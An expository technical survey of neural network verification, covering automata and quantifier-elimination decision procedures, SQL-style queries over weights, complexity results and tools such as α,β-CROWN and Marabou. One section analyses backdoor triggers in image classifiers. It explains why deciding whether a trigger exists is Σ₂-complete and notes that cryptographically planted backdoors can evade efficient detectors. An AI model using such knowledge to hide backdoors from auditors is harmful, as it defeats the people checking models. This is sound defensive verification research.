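To check whether a network N with two inputs and one output is surjective, the algorithm builds an automaton that accepts exactly the triples (x₁, x₂, y) with N(x₁, x₂) = y. Deleting the rows for x₁ and x₂ leaves an automaton that accepts the outputs N can produce, and its complement accepts the outputs N cannot produce. If the complement accepts a word such as −1.000…, then −1 is a counterexample. If the complement accepts nothing, N is surjective.

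The automata can also decide some properties that linear real arithmetic cannot express. A whole number can be written with only zeros after the point, which an automaton can easily check, so the language can include "x is a whole number". A user could then exclude counterexamples such as the applicant in the SOCRATES experiment whose age value was 2.8769. One of Bollig's exercises adds "x is a power of two" in the same way.

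The computationally demanding operation is the complement, which can make an automaton exponentially larger. Each quantifier alternation requires another complement after a projection, so these exponential increases could in principle be repeated without a fixed limit. Bollig cites two results that rule this out. Boigelot, Jodogne and Wolper showed that these formulas always have a deterministic "weak" automaton, in which states on a common cycle are either all accepting or all non-accepting. Swapping the accepting and non-accepting states of such an automaton complements it. Klaedtke then showed that the size of the smallest such automaton is at most doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

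### Deciding a formula by eliminating variables

Quantifier elimination replaces a formula that begins with ∃x by an equivalent one without x. For linear conditions joined by "and", a classical method called Fourier–Motzkin elimination does this. It rewrites each condition as a lower or an upper bound on x. A suitable x exists exactly when every lower bound is at most every upper bound, so

∃x (y ≤ x ∧ 2 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ z) becomes y ≤ z ∧ 2 ≤ z

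If x has only upper bounds, a small enough x always satisfies them, so those conditions disappear. If an equation gives x in terms of the other variables, the method substitutes that expression for x. If the formula contains "or", the method treats each case separately. It rewrites "for all x, P holds" as "there is no x for which P fails".

For the maximum network, surjectivity requires that for every y there are x₁ and x₂ with max(x₁, x₂) = y. The three ReLU units give eight combinations of cases, and one of them is enough to settle the question. Suppose the first unit is on, the second is off and the third passes on −x₂. This requires x₁ > x₂ and x₂ ≤ 0, and the output is x₁, as in the earlier table of activation patterns. Substituting y for x₁ leaves

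∃x₂ (x₂ < y ∧ x₂ ≤ 0)

Both conditions are upper bounds on x₂, so they disappear, and this case is possible for every y. The network is surjective.

The network ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has only one unit and therefore two cases:

- If the unit is off, then x₁ ≤ x₂ and y = 0. The condition on x₁ is an upper bound, so it disappears, leaving y = 0.
- If the unit is on, then x₁ > x₂ and y = x₁ − x₂. Substituting y + x₂ for x₁ turns the inequality into y > 0, and x₂ no longer appears.

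Together the cases give y ≥ 0, so the network's possible outputs are exactly the nonnegative numbers. Surjectivity therefore reduces to the sentence ∀y (y ≥ 0), which is false because y = −1 is a counterexample. Running the network on any number of inputs could not have proved that it never outputs −1.

Both steps of the method can make the formula much longer. Eliminating a variable with ten lower and ten upper bounds produces 100 new conditions, and treating cases separately can require writing out all the combinations that the translation avoided.

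If the formula has free variables, elimination produces a description of all the values that satisfy it, such as y ≥ 0 in the last example, rather than a yes or no answer. *Query languages for neural networks* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats formulas as database queries. A query could compute how much an input feature must change before the output changes noticeably, or the slope of the network's function at some point.

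### How much the wording matters

The decision procedure accepts any formula, but two formulas for the same property can differ greatly in length. For example, a network that predicts votes for a candidate from the ages of m people should be permutation invariant, meaning that its prediction should not depend on the order in which the ages are listed. Bollig's formula for this property contains one condition for each of the m! orders. For ten people that is 3,628,800 conditions, and the translation inserts a copy of the network into each one.

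Two conditions are enough:

∀x, y (N(x₁, x₂, x₃, …, xₘ) = y → N(x₂, x₁, x₃, …, xₘ) = y ∧ N(x₂, x₃, …, xₘ, x₁) = y)

One condition requires the output to stay the same when the first two entries are swapped, and the other requires this when the first entry moves to the end, which rotates the list. If both hold, no sequence of swaps and rotations changes the output, and such sequences can produce every order. To swap the last two of three entries, rotating (x₁, x₂, x₃) gives (x₂, x₃, x₁), swapping gives (x₃, x₂, x₁), and rotating twice gives (x₁, x₃, x₂). In longer lists, any two neighbours can be exchanged by rotating them to the front, swapping them and rotating until the other entries are back in place. Enough of these exchanges can put a list into any order. The new formula contains three copies of the network however many people there are.

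Other formulas can be shortened too. To require that two networks choose the same label, Bollig's notes list every set of labels that could tie for the highest score, up to 2^n sets for n labels. A shorter formula requires, for each label, that it has the highest score in one network exactly when it does in the other. Bollig's specification of a network that sorts m inputs lists all m! orders. A shorter formula encodes a simple sorting method as a series of steps, each of which compares two neighbours and swaps them if they are out of order, and requires the network's output to match the result. For ten numbers, 45 steps are enough.

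Wording can also change the meaning of a property. One query in the 2024 paper looks for a counterfactual explanation, meaning the smallest change to a rejected loan application a that would get it accepted:

F(x) > 0.9 ∧ ∀y (F(y) > 0.9 → d(x, a) ≤ d(y, a))

Here F(x) is the network's score for application x, and d is a distance. If a is rejected, no x satisfies this formula. A ReLU network is continuous, so from any accepted x one can move slightly closer to a and still score above 0.9. Quantifier elimination would therefore return "false" even if many applications are accepted. Replacing > with ≥ fixes the query, provided that some application reaches 0.9.

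### Querying the weights as data

NNL treats a network as a black box, because its formulas can mention only inputs and outputs. Another general approach stores the network as a graph and queries it. Grohe (2026), in *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models*, calls querying "the database version of model checking".

The language that Grohe and colleagues use for this is FO(SUM), which is first-order logic with sums and serves as a simplified model of the database language SQL. Its variables range over the network's units instead of the real numbers. It can look up weights, do arithmetic with them and add up values over all units that meet a condition. For a network with one input, one hidden layer and one output, this formula checks whether the output is positive when the input is v:

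0 < b(out) + Σ_u w(u, out) · ReLU(w(in, u) · v + b(u))

The sum is over the hidden units u, w(u, out) is the weight of the connection from u to the output, and b(u) is the constant that u adds. A program can evaluate any such formula by trying every unit, since there are finitely many. FO(SUM) can also express questions that NNL cannot, such as whether removing a particular unit changes the output for a given input by less than ε.

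Checking a property of all inputs is less straightforward, because there are infinitely many of them and FO(SUM) cannot quantify over real numbers. The network's function is piecewise linear, however, and the weights determine where the pieces begin and end. Suppose a speed controller with one input computes

N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 60)

and must never output more than 70. The slope of the function can change only where a unit switches on or off. For unit u that happens at −b(u)/w(in, u), which gives x = 0 and x = 60 here. The outputs at these points are 0 and 60, and the function is flat to the left of the first and to the right of the second. So the output never exceeds 60. For any network of this shape, the property holds if no such point has an output above 70, the leftmost slope is not negative and the rightmost slope is not positive. FO(SUM) can express all three conditions.

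The main theorem of Grohe and colleagues, which they summarise as "SQL can verify neural networks", generalises this. For any linear first-order sentence about a network's inputs and output, and any fixed number of inputs and layers, there is an FO(SUM) sentence that is true of exactly the same networks with that many inputs and layers. With several inputs, the pieces are regions with flat boundaries. The proof divides the space further into cells on which each linear condition in the sentence is either true everywhere or false everywhere. A short list of units can identify each cell, so "for all real numbers" becomes "for all cells", which FO(SUM) can express as a condition on units.

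The translated sentence depends on the property and the number of inputs and layers, but not on the weights or the number of units in each hidden layer. A user could therefore translate a property once and evaluate the sentence again after each retraining. Evaluation takes time polynomial in the size of the network, but the theorem does not guarantee that the sentence is short. Grohe lists it as an open question whether the theorem extends to properties that multiply unknowns and to networks with any number of inputs.

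At a fixed depth, FO(SUM) can also express some input-output properties that first-order logic over the reals cannot, even with multiplication. One such property is that the integral of the network's function from 0 to 1 is zero. The proof uses functions that are zero except for spikes of equal size, some pointing up and some down. The integral is zero exactly when there are as many upward spikes as downward ones, and first-order logic cannot express that two finite sets have the same size.

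If the depth is not fixed, FO(SUM) can express hardly anything about a network's function, not even whether N(0) = 0. A formula can follow connections for only a limited number of steps, and any connection can be replaced by a longer chain that passes on the same value. *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues, 2026) adds recursion to the language so that it can compute a network's output at any depth. A restricted version of the extended language still runs in polynomial time. Unless P = NP, however, this version cannot express whether the output is nonzero for some input, because that question is NP-hard even for networks with one input and one output. The paper recovers all linear properties with a much more powerful form of repetition that can rebuild the whole graph at each step, which it calls something of a "nuclear option". According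 to the paper, the main challenge for fixed depth is now to find good ways to implement the queries.

### What people have implemented

Gerarts, Steegmans and Van den Bussche (2025), in *SQL4NN*, demonstrated such queries on an ordinary laptop with DuckDB, a standard database system. They stored each network in two tables, one for the units and one for the connections. Most of the demonstration concerned particular inputs or the network's structure. They used SQL queries to recognise handwritten digits with a small image network, find units whose incoming weights were all close to zero, and measure how much each of an image's 784 pixels affected the result. The pixel measurement was too slow to run interactively as a single query, so they ran the 784 evaluations separately.

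In experiments starting from networks with 784 inputs and four layers of 10,000 hidden units, the running time of evaluation grew linearly with the number of layers and quadratically with the number of units per layer. This is expected, since the number of connections grows the same way.

The queries about all possible inputs covered much simpler networks, with one input, one hidden layer and one output. For a network trained to imitate a sine wave, the database computed the points where the slope changes, the slopes between them and the integral over one period, which should be zero. Gerarts and colleagues describe the demonstration as practical confirmation of the theorem. It confirms the idea in the simplest case but does not test the hard part of the proof, which is constructing the cells for several inputs.

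For full NNL, nobody appears to have published an implementation that takes a trained network and an arbitrary sentence. The closest work, *Verifying And Interpreting Neural Networks using Finite Automata* (Sälzer, Alsmann and colleagues, 2022), is theoretical. It translates ReLU networks directly into Büchi automata, and Bollig's proof reuses several of its constructions. The translation builds an automaton for each unit, intersects the automata within each layer, and connects the layers by matching the outputs of one with the inputs of the next. Checking local robustness, or whether any allowed input leads to an unwanted output, then amounts to checking whether an automaton accepts anything.

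They call the approach "conceptual rather than practical" and report no implementation or experiments. The approach also covers only part of NNL. Its automata belong to a class that is closed under union and intersection but not under complement, so it does not handle quantifier alternation. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) later used the same encoding to prove a theorem about networks that control a machine. For certain machines, an algorithm can find any unsafe state the system can reach, though the search may never end if no unsafe state is reachable.

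The automaton has up to exponentially many states in the size of the network, which includes the digits of the weights. Sälzer and colleagues show that no translation can avoid this in general unless P = NP. Even a single unit can need many states. In Bollig's network with weights like those from training, one unit computes z = 0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂ before applying ReLU. An automaton can check this equation digit by digit for positive numbers by tracking the difference between 100z and 33x₁ + 20x₂ over the digits read so far. The difference can take 154 whole-number values before it becomes too large for later digits to correct, and the automaton needs a state for each. With six decimal places in the weights instead of two, this unit could need more than a million states.

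Quantifier elimination has not proved more practical. Grohe and colleagues say that, for a fixed query and number of inputs, it can in principle answer questions about ReLU networks in polynomial time. But they call the algorithms "notoriously complex" and use the black-box language mainly as a benchmark for what other languages can express. Bollig suggests that automata, by contrast, may run well in practice because their size is bounded. The translation from NNL produces ordinary arithmetic, so someone could try one of several existing automata libraries for arithmetic on small networks without designing a new algorithm.

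## How the cost grows with the quantifiers in a property

The difficulty of deciding an NNL sentence depends largely on its blocks of quantifiers. A block is a run of quantifiers of the same kind, so ∀x ∀x′ is one block and ∀y ∃x is two. One block is enough to make verification NP-hard or co-NP-hard, and each further block can move the problem up one level of the polynomial hierarchy.

### One block of quantifiers

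The basic problem with one block is reachability: is there an input that meets certain linear constraints and whose output meets certain others? Verifiers solve this problem whenever they search for a counterexample. Bollig proves that it is NP-hard by turning logical formulas into networks. One of these formulas is

(X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ ¬X₃) ∧ (¬X₂ ∨ X₃ ∨ X₄)

Each bracket is a clause that joins three variables or negated variables with "or". Deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies a formula of this shape is 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem.

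The network has one input per variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. For a clause whose variables have the values r₁, r₂ and r₃, it computes

1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃)

This is 0 if all three values are 0, and 1 if at least one is 1. For a negated variable, the network uses 1 − r in place of r. It then adds the results, so when every input is 0 or 1, the output is the number of true clauses. The input (0, 1, 1, 0) makes all three clauses true, so the output is 3.

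But the inputs can be any real numbers. If every input is 0.5, the three values in each clause add up to 1.5, and every clause counts as true whatever the formula is. The network therefore also computes, for each input r,

ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5

which is 0 only when r is 0 or 1. The reachability question is whether some input makes all these extra outputs 0 and the clause count 3. The answer is yes exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so a fast algorithm for reachability would also solve 3-SAT, and with it every problem in NP.

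Reachability is also in NP. The certificate is the activation pattern of a solution, which takes one bit per ReLU unit. Once the pattern is fixed, all the constraints are linear, including those that set which units are on. Linear programming can then find a solution, or show that none exists, in polynomial time. A network without ReLU units has no pattern to guess, so its reachability problem is in P. For a property that begins with "for all", the certificate proves that the property is false, so checking these properties is co-NP-complete.

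Very simple networks are enough for NP-hardness. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer, one output and no constraints on the input. They proved that deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-complete. Their proof uses graphs whose edges have positive or negative weights. The NP-complete question is whether the vertices can form two groups such that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. The network has one input per vertex and computes

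Σ w(i, j) · (ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ))

where the sum is over all edges. The two ReLU terms add up to the distance between xᵢ and xⱼ. If the inputs are 1 for one group and 0 for the other, the output is the total weight of the edges between them.

If any input gives a positive output, some grouping does too. When the vertices are sorted by their input values, each gap between neighbouring values splits them into a lower and an upper group. The network's output is the sum, over all gaps, of the gap's width times the weight of the edges that cross it, so if the output is positive, at least one of the splits must have positive weight. The result also holds for inputs restricted to a small box, so the difficulty doesn't come from a complicated set of allowed inputs.

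### Several blocks

Sontag proved in 1985 that deciding sentences of linear real arithmetic with k alternating quantifier blocks is complete for level k of the polynomial hierarchy. The second level has two classes, Σ₂ for sentences of the form ∃∀ and Π₂ for those of the form ∀∃.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* applies this theorem to networks. Translating a network into arithmetic adds no quantifier blocks, so a property with k blocks is at level k or lower. The usual argument, based on guessing an activation pattern and solving a linear program, is the case k = 1. The result covers every activation function made of finitely many linear pieces with rational coefficients, including step functions. It doesn't cover properties that quantify over the weights, because those properties are not linear.

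The table classifies the five test properties that NNL can fully express. It also includes non-interference, a security property that requires the output not to depend on the secret part of the input.

| Property | Quantifiers | Complexity for ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | ∀x | co-NP-complete |
| Monotonicity | ∀x, x′ | co-NP-complete |
| Equivalence of two networks | ∀x | co-NP-complete |
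| Non-interference | ∀x, x′ | co-NP-complete |
| Surjectivity, one output | ∀y ∃x | NP-complete for one hidden layer |
| Surjectivity, several outputs | ∀y ∃x | in Π₂; completeness open |
| A backdoor trigger exists, finitely many pixel values | ∃t ∀x | Σ₂-complete |
| A backdoor trigger exists, real pixel values | ∃t ∀x | in Σ₂; completeness open |

The number of quantifier blocks gives only an upper limit on the difficulty of checking a property, as surjectivity illustrates. If a network has no constant terms, doubling its input doubles its output. Scaling an input with a positive output therefore produces every positive number, and scaling one with a negative output produces every negative number. Constant terms don't change whether a network is surjective, because their effect becomes negligible for large inputs. A network with one output is surjective exactly when its version without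 constants takes both a positive and a negative value, so checking surjectivity reduces to two reachability questions.

This shortcut fails for networks with several outputs. If a network computes (x, x), each output takes both positive and negative values, but the network can never produce (1, 2). Froese and colleagues left the complexity of this case open but suspected that it is Π₂-complete.

### Monotonicity, equivalence and non-interference

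Proving these properties co-NP-hard requires a network that can detect a satisfying assignment without extra outputs to force its inputs to 0 or 1. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* uses a network in which the value of "X is true" rises from 0 to 1 as the input for X goes from 0.5 to 1, and the value of "X is false" rises from 0 to 1 as that input goes from 0.5 down to 0. A clause's value is the sum of the values of its three parts, capped at 1, and C(z) is the sum of all the clause values for the input z. When every entry of z is 0 or 1, C(z) is the number of true clauses. For any other z, rounding every entry to 0 or 1 never lowers C(z).

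For a formula with m clauses, the detector is

S(z) = ReLU(C(z) − (m − 1))

If the formula is unsatisfiable, C(z) never exceeds m − 1, so S is zero everywhere. If it is satisfiable, S reaches 1 at a satisfying assignment.

- S is equivalent to a network that always outputs zero exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so checking equivalence is co-NP-hard.
- For monotonicity, add an input t between 0 and 1 and compute ReLU(S(z) − t). If S is always zero, so is this output, and the network is monotone in t. If S(z) = c for some positive c, raising t from 0 to c lowers the output from c to 0, which breaks monotonicity.
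- For non-interference, declare every input secret. The property then requires a constant output, and S is constant exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

An unmodified equivalence checker can decide non-interference. It compares two copies of the network that receive the same public input p but different secret inputs s and s′. The network satisfies non-interference if N(p, s) = N(p, s′) for all p, s and s′.

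Exact non-interference is too strict for most trained networks, because any correlation with the secret in the training data can leave a small dependence. The same paper suggests comparing two groups instead: every output for one group must be close to some output for the other, and vice versa. This has the form ∀x ∃x′ and is in Π₂. The paper concludes that the easy property and the useful one are exactly one alternation apart. But simply adding a tolerance doesn't require an alternation:

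∀p, s, s′ |N(p, s) − N(p, s′)| ≤ δ

This property has one block of quantifiers, so it is still in co-NP. It limits how much the secret can change any individual's output, whereas the ∀∃ version compares the sets of outputs for two groups.

Some properties outside NNL are no harder to check than those within it. One example is whether all inputs leading to a given region of outputs lie within a distance δ of each other, so that an output reveals roughly what its input was. Euclidean distance involves squares, which NNL cannot express, but checking this property is still co-NP-complete. For fixed activation patterns, the possible pairs of inputs form a region with flat sides. If the distance has a maximum over this region, it occurs at a corner, whose coordinates are short enough to serve as a certificate that the property fails. If the distance is unbounded, the certificate can be a direction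 in which it grows forever.

### Why backdoors are harder than robustness

The Σ₂-completeness result for backdoors assumes that each pixel of the trigger takes one of finitely many values, as in a digital image. The problem is to decide whether some trigger forces the label ℓ on every allowed image. The proof starts from another Σ₂-complete problem, which is to decide whether a logical formula with two groups of variables, u and v, has a choice of u that makes it false for every v. The u variables become the trigger's pixels, and the v variables become the rest of the image. The network counts how many of the formula's m clauses are true and outputs ℓ when the count is below m − ½, so a trigger works if, with its choice of u, no v makes all m clauses true.

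A small example has one trigger pixel u, one other pixel v, and the formula (u ∨ v) ∧ (¬u ∨ ¬v), which is true when the pixels differ. Here 0 is black and 1 is white. A black trigger fails on an image whose other pixel is white, because both clauses are then true and the count of 2 is above the threshold of 1.5. A white trigger fails for the same reason when the other pixel is black, so this network has no black or white trigger.

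A robustness verifier could check a single candidate trigger by testing whether the network assigns label ℓ to every image that contains it. For a sticker of nine black or white pixels, 512 such checks determine whether a trigger exists. With 256 grey levels per pixel, the number rises to about 5 × 10²¹. The paper shows that no method can always replace this search with polynomially many checks unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Such a method would let a polynomial-time algorithm with access to an NP solver decide a Σ₂-complete problem, and therefore every problem in the hierarchy. The hierarchy would then collapse to a level just above NP and co-NP, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely.

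This result concerns triggers whose size can grow. For a trigger of nine pixels with two possible values each, 512 checks are always enough, although each check is still a co-NP problem. Practical scanners such as Neural Cleanse search heuristically for triggers, so they can miss one. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to plant a backdoor that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient detector can find. Their result is about one particular way of planting backdoors, and it neither implies nor follows from the Σ₂ result, which is about the worst case over all networks.

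For triggers with real pixel values, the problem is still in Σ₂, but no one has proved that it is complete. The small example shows why the same proof doesn't work. If the trigger pixel is 0.5, the network computes 0 for both "u is true" and "u is false". Only the other pixel can then contribute to the count, so the count never exceeds 1 and label ℓ always wins. The grey pixel is therefore a trigger, even though no choice of u in the formula corresponds to one. Some scanners search over continuous pixel values so that they can use gradients. The paper suggests that searching this way may be one reason they sometimes report triggers that nobody planted.

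### No limit on the number of blocks

For any fixed number of quantifier blocks, the problem is in the polynomial hierarchy and therefore in PSPACE. NNL doesn't limit the number of blocks, and deciding all of its sentences is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE. This is because evaluating logical formulas with quantifiers over true and false is PSPACE-complete, and any such formula becomes a sentence of linear real arithmetic if we replace each variable X by the condition x > 0. The resulting sentence doesn't involve a network, so the problem is this hard even without one.

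Bollig cites an algorithm that decides real arithmetic in doubly exponential time, even when formulas multiply variables. Since the translation from NNL to real arithmetic is short, this upper bound also applies to NNL. Doubly exponential functions grow so fast that 2^(2^n) has 309 digits when n = 10.

### Networks with few inputs or few layers

Controllers often have only a few inputs, which limits how many activation patterns can occur. With one hidden layer and two inputs, each unit switches on or off along a line in the plane. A layer of 300 units then has at most 45,151 activation patterns, far fewer than 2^300. With five inputs, the limit is about 20 billion.

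An algorithm can list these regions layer by layer. It first splits the input space along the boundaries where units in the first hidden layer switch. Within each region, the inputs to the next layer are linear, so it can split the region again in the same way. It then solves a linear program for each final region. For d inputs, ℓ layers including the output layer, and at most n units per hidden layer, the time is

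n^((ℓ−1)·d) × (a polynomial in the size of the network)

An algorithm with a running time like 2^d · n³, where the exponent of n does not depend on d, would be much better. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) shows that no such algorithm exists if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. This widely used hypothesis implies that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Under this assumption, the exponent of n must grow in proportion to d for networks with a fixed number of layers, even for deciding whether the output is ever positive.

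The proof that reachability is NP-hard can't show this, because its network needs one input for every variable in the formula. Froese and colleagues start instead from a graph in which each vertex has one of k colours, and ask whether it contains k vertices, one of each colour, that are all connected to each other. The network needs only k inputs, one per colour. Each vertex gets a whole number, chosen so that every pair has a different sum, as with 1, 2, 4 and 8.

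For each colour, the network's output has a narrow spike of height 1 wherever that colour's input equals the number of a vertex of that colour. For each pair of colours, it has another spike wherever the two inputs add up to the sum of two vertices joined by an edge. For example, an edge between vertices 2 and 8 gives a spike where the inputs add up to 10, a sum that no other pair of vertices produces. Each spike takes three ReLU units. With three colours, the output reaches 6 if there are three vertices, one of each colour, that are all joined to each other, because three spikes come from the vertices and three from the edges. Otherwise, the output is at most 5.

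Adding layers has a similar effect. Even for a network with one input, deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard when depth is unlimited, and the exponent in the running time must grow with the number of layers. The database queries of Grohe and colleagues run in polynomial time for a fixed number of inputs and layers, but under the same hypothesis the degree of the polynomial must grow with both numbers. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help in general, since approximating a network's maximum to within any constant factor is also NP-hard.

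Injectivity of a single ReLU layer is an exception. Deciding it is co-NP-complete, but in 2024 Froese and colleagues found an algorithm whose running time is (d + 1)^d times a polynomial, where d is the number of inputs. For five inputs, the first factor is 7,776 however many units the layer has. A layer is injective exactly when, in every region, the units that are on carry enough information to recover the input. The algorithm searches for a region where they don't. At each step it finds a set of at most d + 1 units, at least one of which must be on, and tries each in turn. Each choice adds an independent piece of information about the input, so the search goes at most d steps deep. According to the 2026 paper by Froese and colleagues, under standard assumptions no comparable algorithm exists for networks with two or more hidden layers.

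### Comparison with model checking

CTL checking looks much faster than network verification because the two are measured by different input sizes. CTL checking takes time proportional to the number of states, while the complexity results for networks use the length of the network's description, which is comparable to a program's text and not to its state graph. If we measured networks by their number of regions, checking a property with one input and one block would be fast too, since it takes only a few linear programs per region.

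CTL has an advantage when a formula switches between "on every path" and "on some path". In AG EF reset, whether a reset is reachable depends only on the current state, so the algorithm can store one answer per state. For a backdoor, whether the network assigns label ℓ to every image depends on the trigger, so storing the answers would take one entry for every possible trigger.

An LTL formula has only one block, because it makes a claim about every run separately. HyperLTL extends LTL with quantifiers over runs, so that a formula can compare them. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025), in *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information*, give the example

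∀π₁ ∀π₂ (G(same public input) → G(same public output))

This is non-interference for a system that runs forever. With one block of quantifiers, a model checker can run two copies of the system side by side and check an ordinary LTL formula, much as a VNN-LIB 2.0 query declares two copies of a network. With k quantifier alternations, the running time is a tower of k exponentials. Complete methods have to complement the system once for each alternation, which Beutner and Finkbeiner consider infeasible in practice. For NNL, the doubly exponential bound holds for any number of alternations, so model checking has no general advantage for properties with alternating quantifiers.

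A method that takes less computation treats a HyperLTL formula of the form ∀π₁ ∃π₂ as a game in which one player builds π₁ step by step and the other responds by building π₂. The property holds if the second player has a winning strategy. It may also hold without one, because the right response can depend on later steps of π₁. Beutner and Finkbeiner extend the method to any sequence of quantifiers by letting each player see only the runs that come earlier in the formula.

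A similar trick can remove an alternation from a property of a network. To prove that the maximum network is surjective, a user can guess that the inputs y and y − 1 always produce the output y. The verifier then only needs to check

∀y N(y, y − 1) = y

which has one block. If the check fails, the guess was wrong, but the network may still be surjective.

### Worst cases and trained networks

The networks in these proofs encode formulas and graphs, so the proofs may have little bearing on trained networks. One reason to hope that trained networks are easier to check is that the encodings depend on carefully chosen weights, and small random changes might destroy them. Similarly, the simplex method for linear programming takes exponential time on some contrived problems, but it is fast on average after slight random changes to any problem. Spielman and Teng introduced this kind of study, called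 smoothed analysis, which helps explain why the simplex method works well in practice.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) studies a model in which an adversary chooses a network and random noise then changes every weight and constant independently. The original weights lie between −1 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005. The paper shows that no sound and complete verifier can have a polynomial average running time for every network the adversary might choose, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. This is true even for networks with one hidden layer and inputs between 0 and 1.

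The main difficulty in the proof is keeping the noise from changing the answer. In Soltanalian's encoding of 3-SAT, each violated clause lowers the network's maximum output by 1/3. If the answer depended on a single violated clause, noise in thousands of weights could easily mask the difference. The proof therefore uses the stronger result that it is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses.

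For m clauses, the network's maximum is m/3 if the formula is satisfiable, and at most 0.3m if every assignment violates a tenth of them. A threshold halfway between these values leaves a margin of m/60, or about 0.017m, on each side. The noise shifts the output by less than 0.01m on average, even at the worst input. The margin and shift both grow in proportion to m, so larger formulas don't make the encoding more sensitive to noise. The probability that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8), or below 0.04% for 64 clauses.

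The adversary still chooses the network before the noise is added, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. The theorem shows only that hard cases do not depend entirely on exact coincidences among the weights. Training may produce networks with another structure that makes them easier to verify, but researchers would have to identify that structure to guarantee fast verification.

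## How existing verifiers handle a wider range of properties

Most neural network verifiers check only whether some input satisfies a given query. This problem is NP-hard, but current tools often solve it within minutes for networks with millions of weights. To check any other property, someone first has to rewrite it as queries of this kind, which is impossible for some properties.

### Branch and bound

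The best complete verifiers use branch and bound. They compute bounds on the value of every unit and use these to bound the output. If the bounds are too loose to answer the query, the verifier picks a ReLU unit that could still be on or off, treats the two cases separately, and computes new bounds for each.

Consider a network with one input and two ReLU units,

N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

and the property that the output never exceeds 0.6 when x is between −1 and 1. The property is true, because the largest output is 0.5, at x = 0.5. Separate bounds for each unit can't prove it. Both units output something between 0 and 1, so these bounds only show that the output is at most 1.

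Better bounds keep track of how each unit depends on x. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(x) lies on or below the straight line that joins its endpoints, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. The network subtracts the second unit, so that unit needs a lower bound. ReLU(z) is at least αz for any α between 0 and 1, which gives

N(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(2x − 1)

Every choice of α gives a valid bound, but some are much tighter than others. With α = 1 the right-hand side reaches 3, and with α = 0 it reaches 1. With α = 1/4 the terms in x cancel and leave 0.75. This is the best bound of this form, but it is still above 0.6.

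The verifier now splits on the first unit. If that unit is off, it outputs 0, and N(x) is at most 0 because the network only subtracts from that output. If the unit is on, it outputs exactly x, so N(x) ≤ x − α(2x − 1), and α = 1/2 gives a bound of 0.5. Both bounds are below 0.6, which proves the property without a split on the second unit.

If a case remains undecided, the verifier splits again. Once it has fixed every unit, a linear program settles each case, so the method is complete. The number of cases can grow exponentially, but good bounds usually settle most of them early. Verifiers also search for counterexamples directly, for instance by repeatedly changing an input in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation.

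SuperSimple, an entry in the 2026 VNN-COMP competition, searches for counterexamples and tunes its bounds in this way but never splits. According to Ladner and colleagues, it found 1,007 counterexamples and proved 544 properties in the main track, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, found 1,182 and proved 1,982. Splitting seems to matter much more for proofs than for counterexamples, although the winner also computes tighter bounds.

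### α,β-CROWN and Marabou

α,β-CROWN is named after two sets of numbers that it tunes. The α values are slopes like the one above. The β values make use of the splits. In a case where a unit is on, its input z is at least 0, so adding βz to an upper bound keeps the bound valid for any β ≥ 0, and a good choice of β can cancel other terms. The tool runs these calculations on a graphics processor. It also has bounds for many functions besides ReLU, such as sines and the attention layers of transformers.

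Marabou is an SMT solver for neural networks. It represents the network as a system of constraints with a variable for each unit's output. For the example, it would look for values of x, u and v with u − v > 0.6, where u and v are the outputs of the two units. If it solves only the linear constraints at first, it may find x = 0.5, u = 0.75 and v = 0. The network can't produce these values, because ReLU(0.5) is 0.5, not 0.75. Marabou then splits on whether that unit is active or inactive, finds no solution in either case, and reports that the property holds.

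Marabou puts the input and output variables in the same system, so it can handle constraints that combine them, such as "the output is at least twice the input". Daggitt and colleagues chose it for this reason in 2022, when tools based on bounds could only check whether one region of inputs led to one region of outputs. Several bound-based tools can now handle such constraints too. Marabou did not enter VNN-COMP in 2025 or 2026, so the competition provides no recent comparison between Marabou and these tools.

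### Turning a property into queries

Daggitt and colleagues use a network N that steers a car based on its current sensor reading x and its previous reading y. They need to prove that

|N(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25 whenever |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25

The first step is to negate the property. In a counterexample, the expression inside the bars is either at least 1.25 or at most −1.25. Marabou's query format has no "or", so each case becomes a separate query with the same bounds on x and y. The property holds if neither query has a solution.

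The number of queries can grow quickly because independent choices multiply. Suppose a network sorts loan applications into "approve", "refer" and "reject", and the bank wants to prove that the network always approves a certain group of applicants. In a counterexample, either "refer" or "reject" scores at least as high as "approve", which gives two cases. Each yes-or-no input must be exactly 0 or 1, so it doubles the number of queries. Ten such inputs give 2 × 2^10 = 2,048 queries, and 20 give more than two million.

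VNN-LIB allows "or", so a single query can contain all these cases, but the verifier still has to deal with them. Another solution, which DNNV also uses, is to append the property to the network as extra layers. These can compute

max(refer, reject) − approve

and the query then only asks whether this number can be at least 0. A few ReLU units are enough to compute the maximum. Bollig's proof that reachability is NP-hard uses similar extra outputs to force inputs to be 0 or 1. The cases are still there, but they are now ordinary ReLU units, and the verifier splits on them only if its bounds are too loose.

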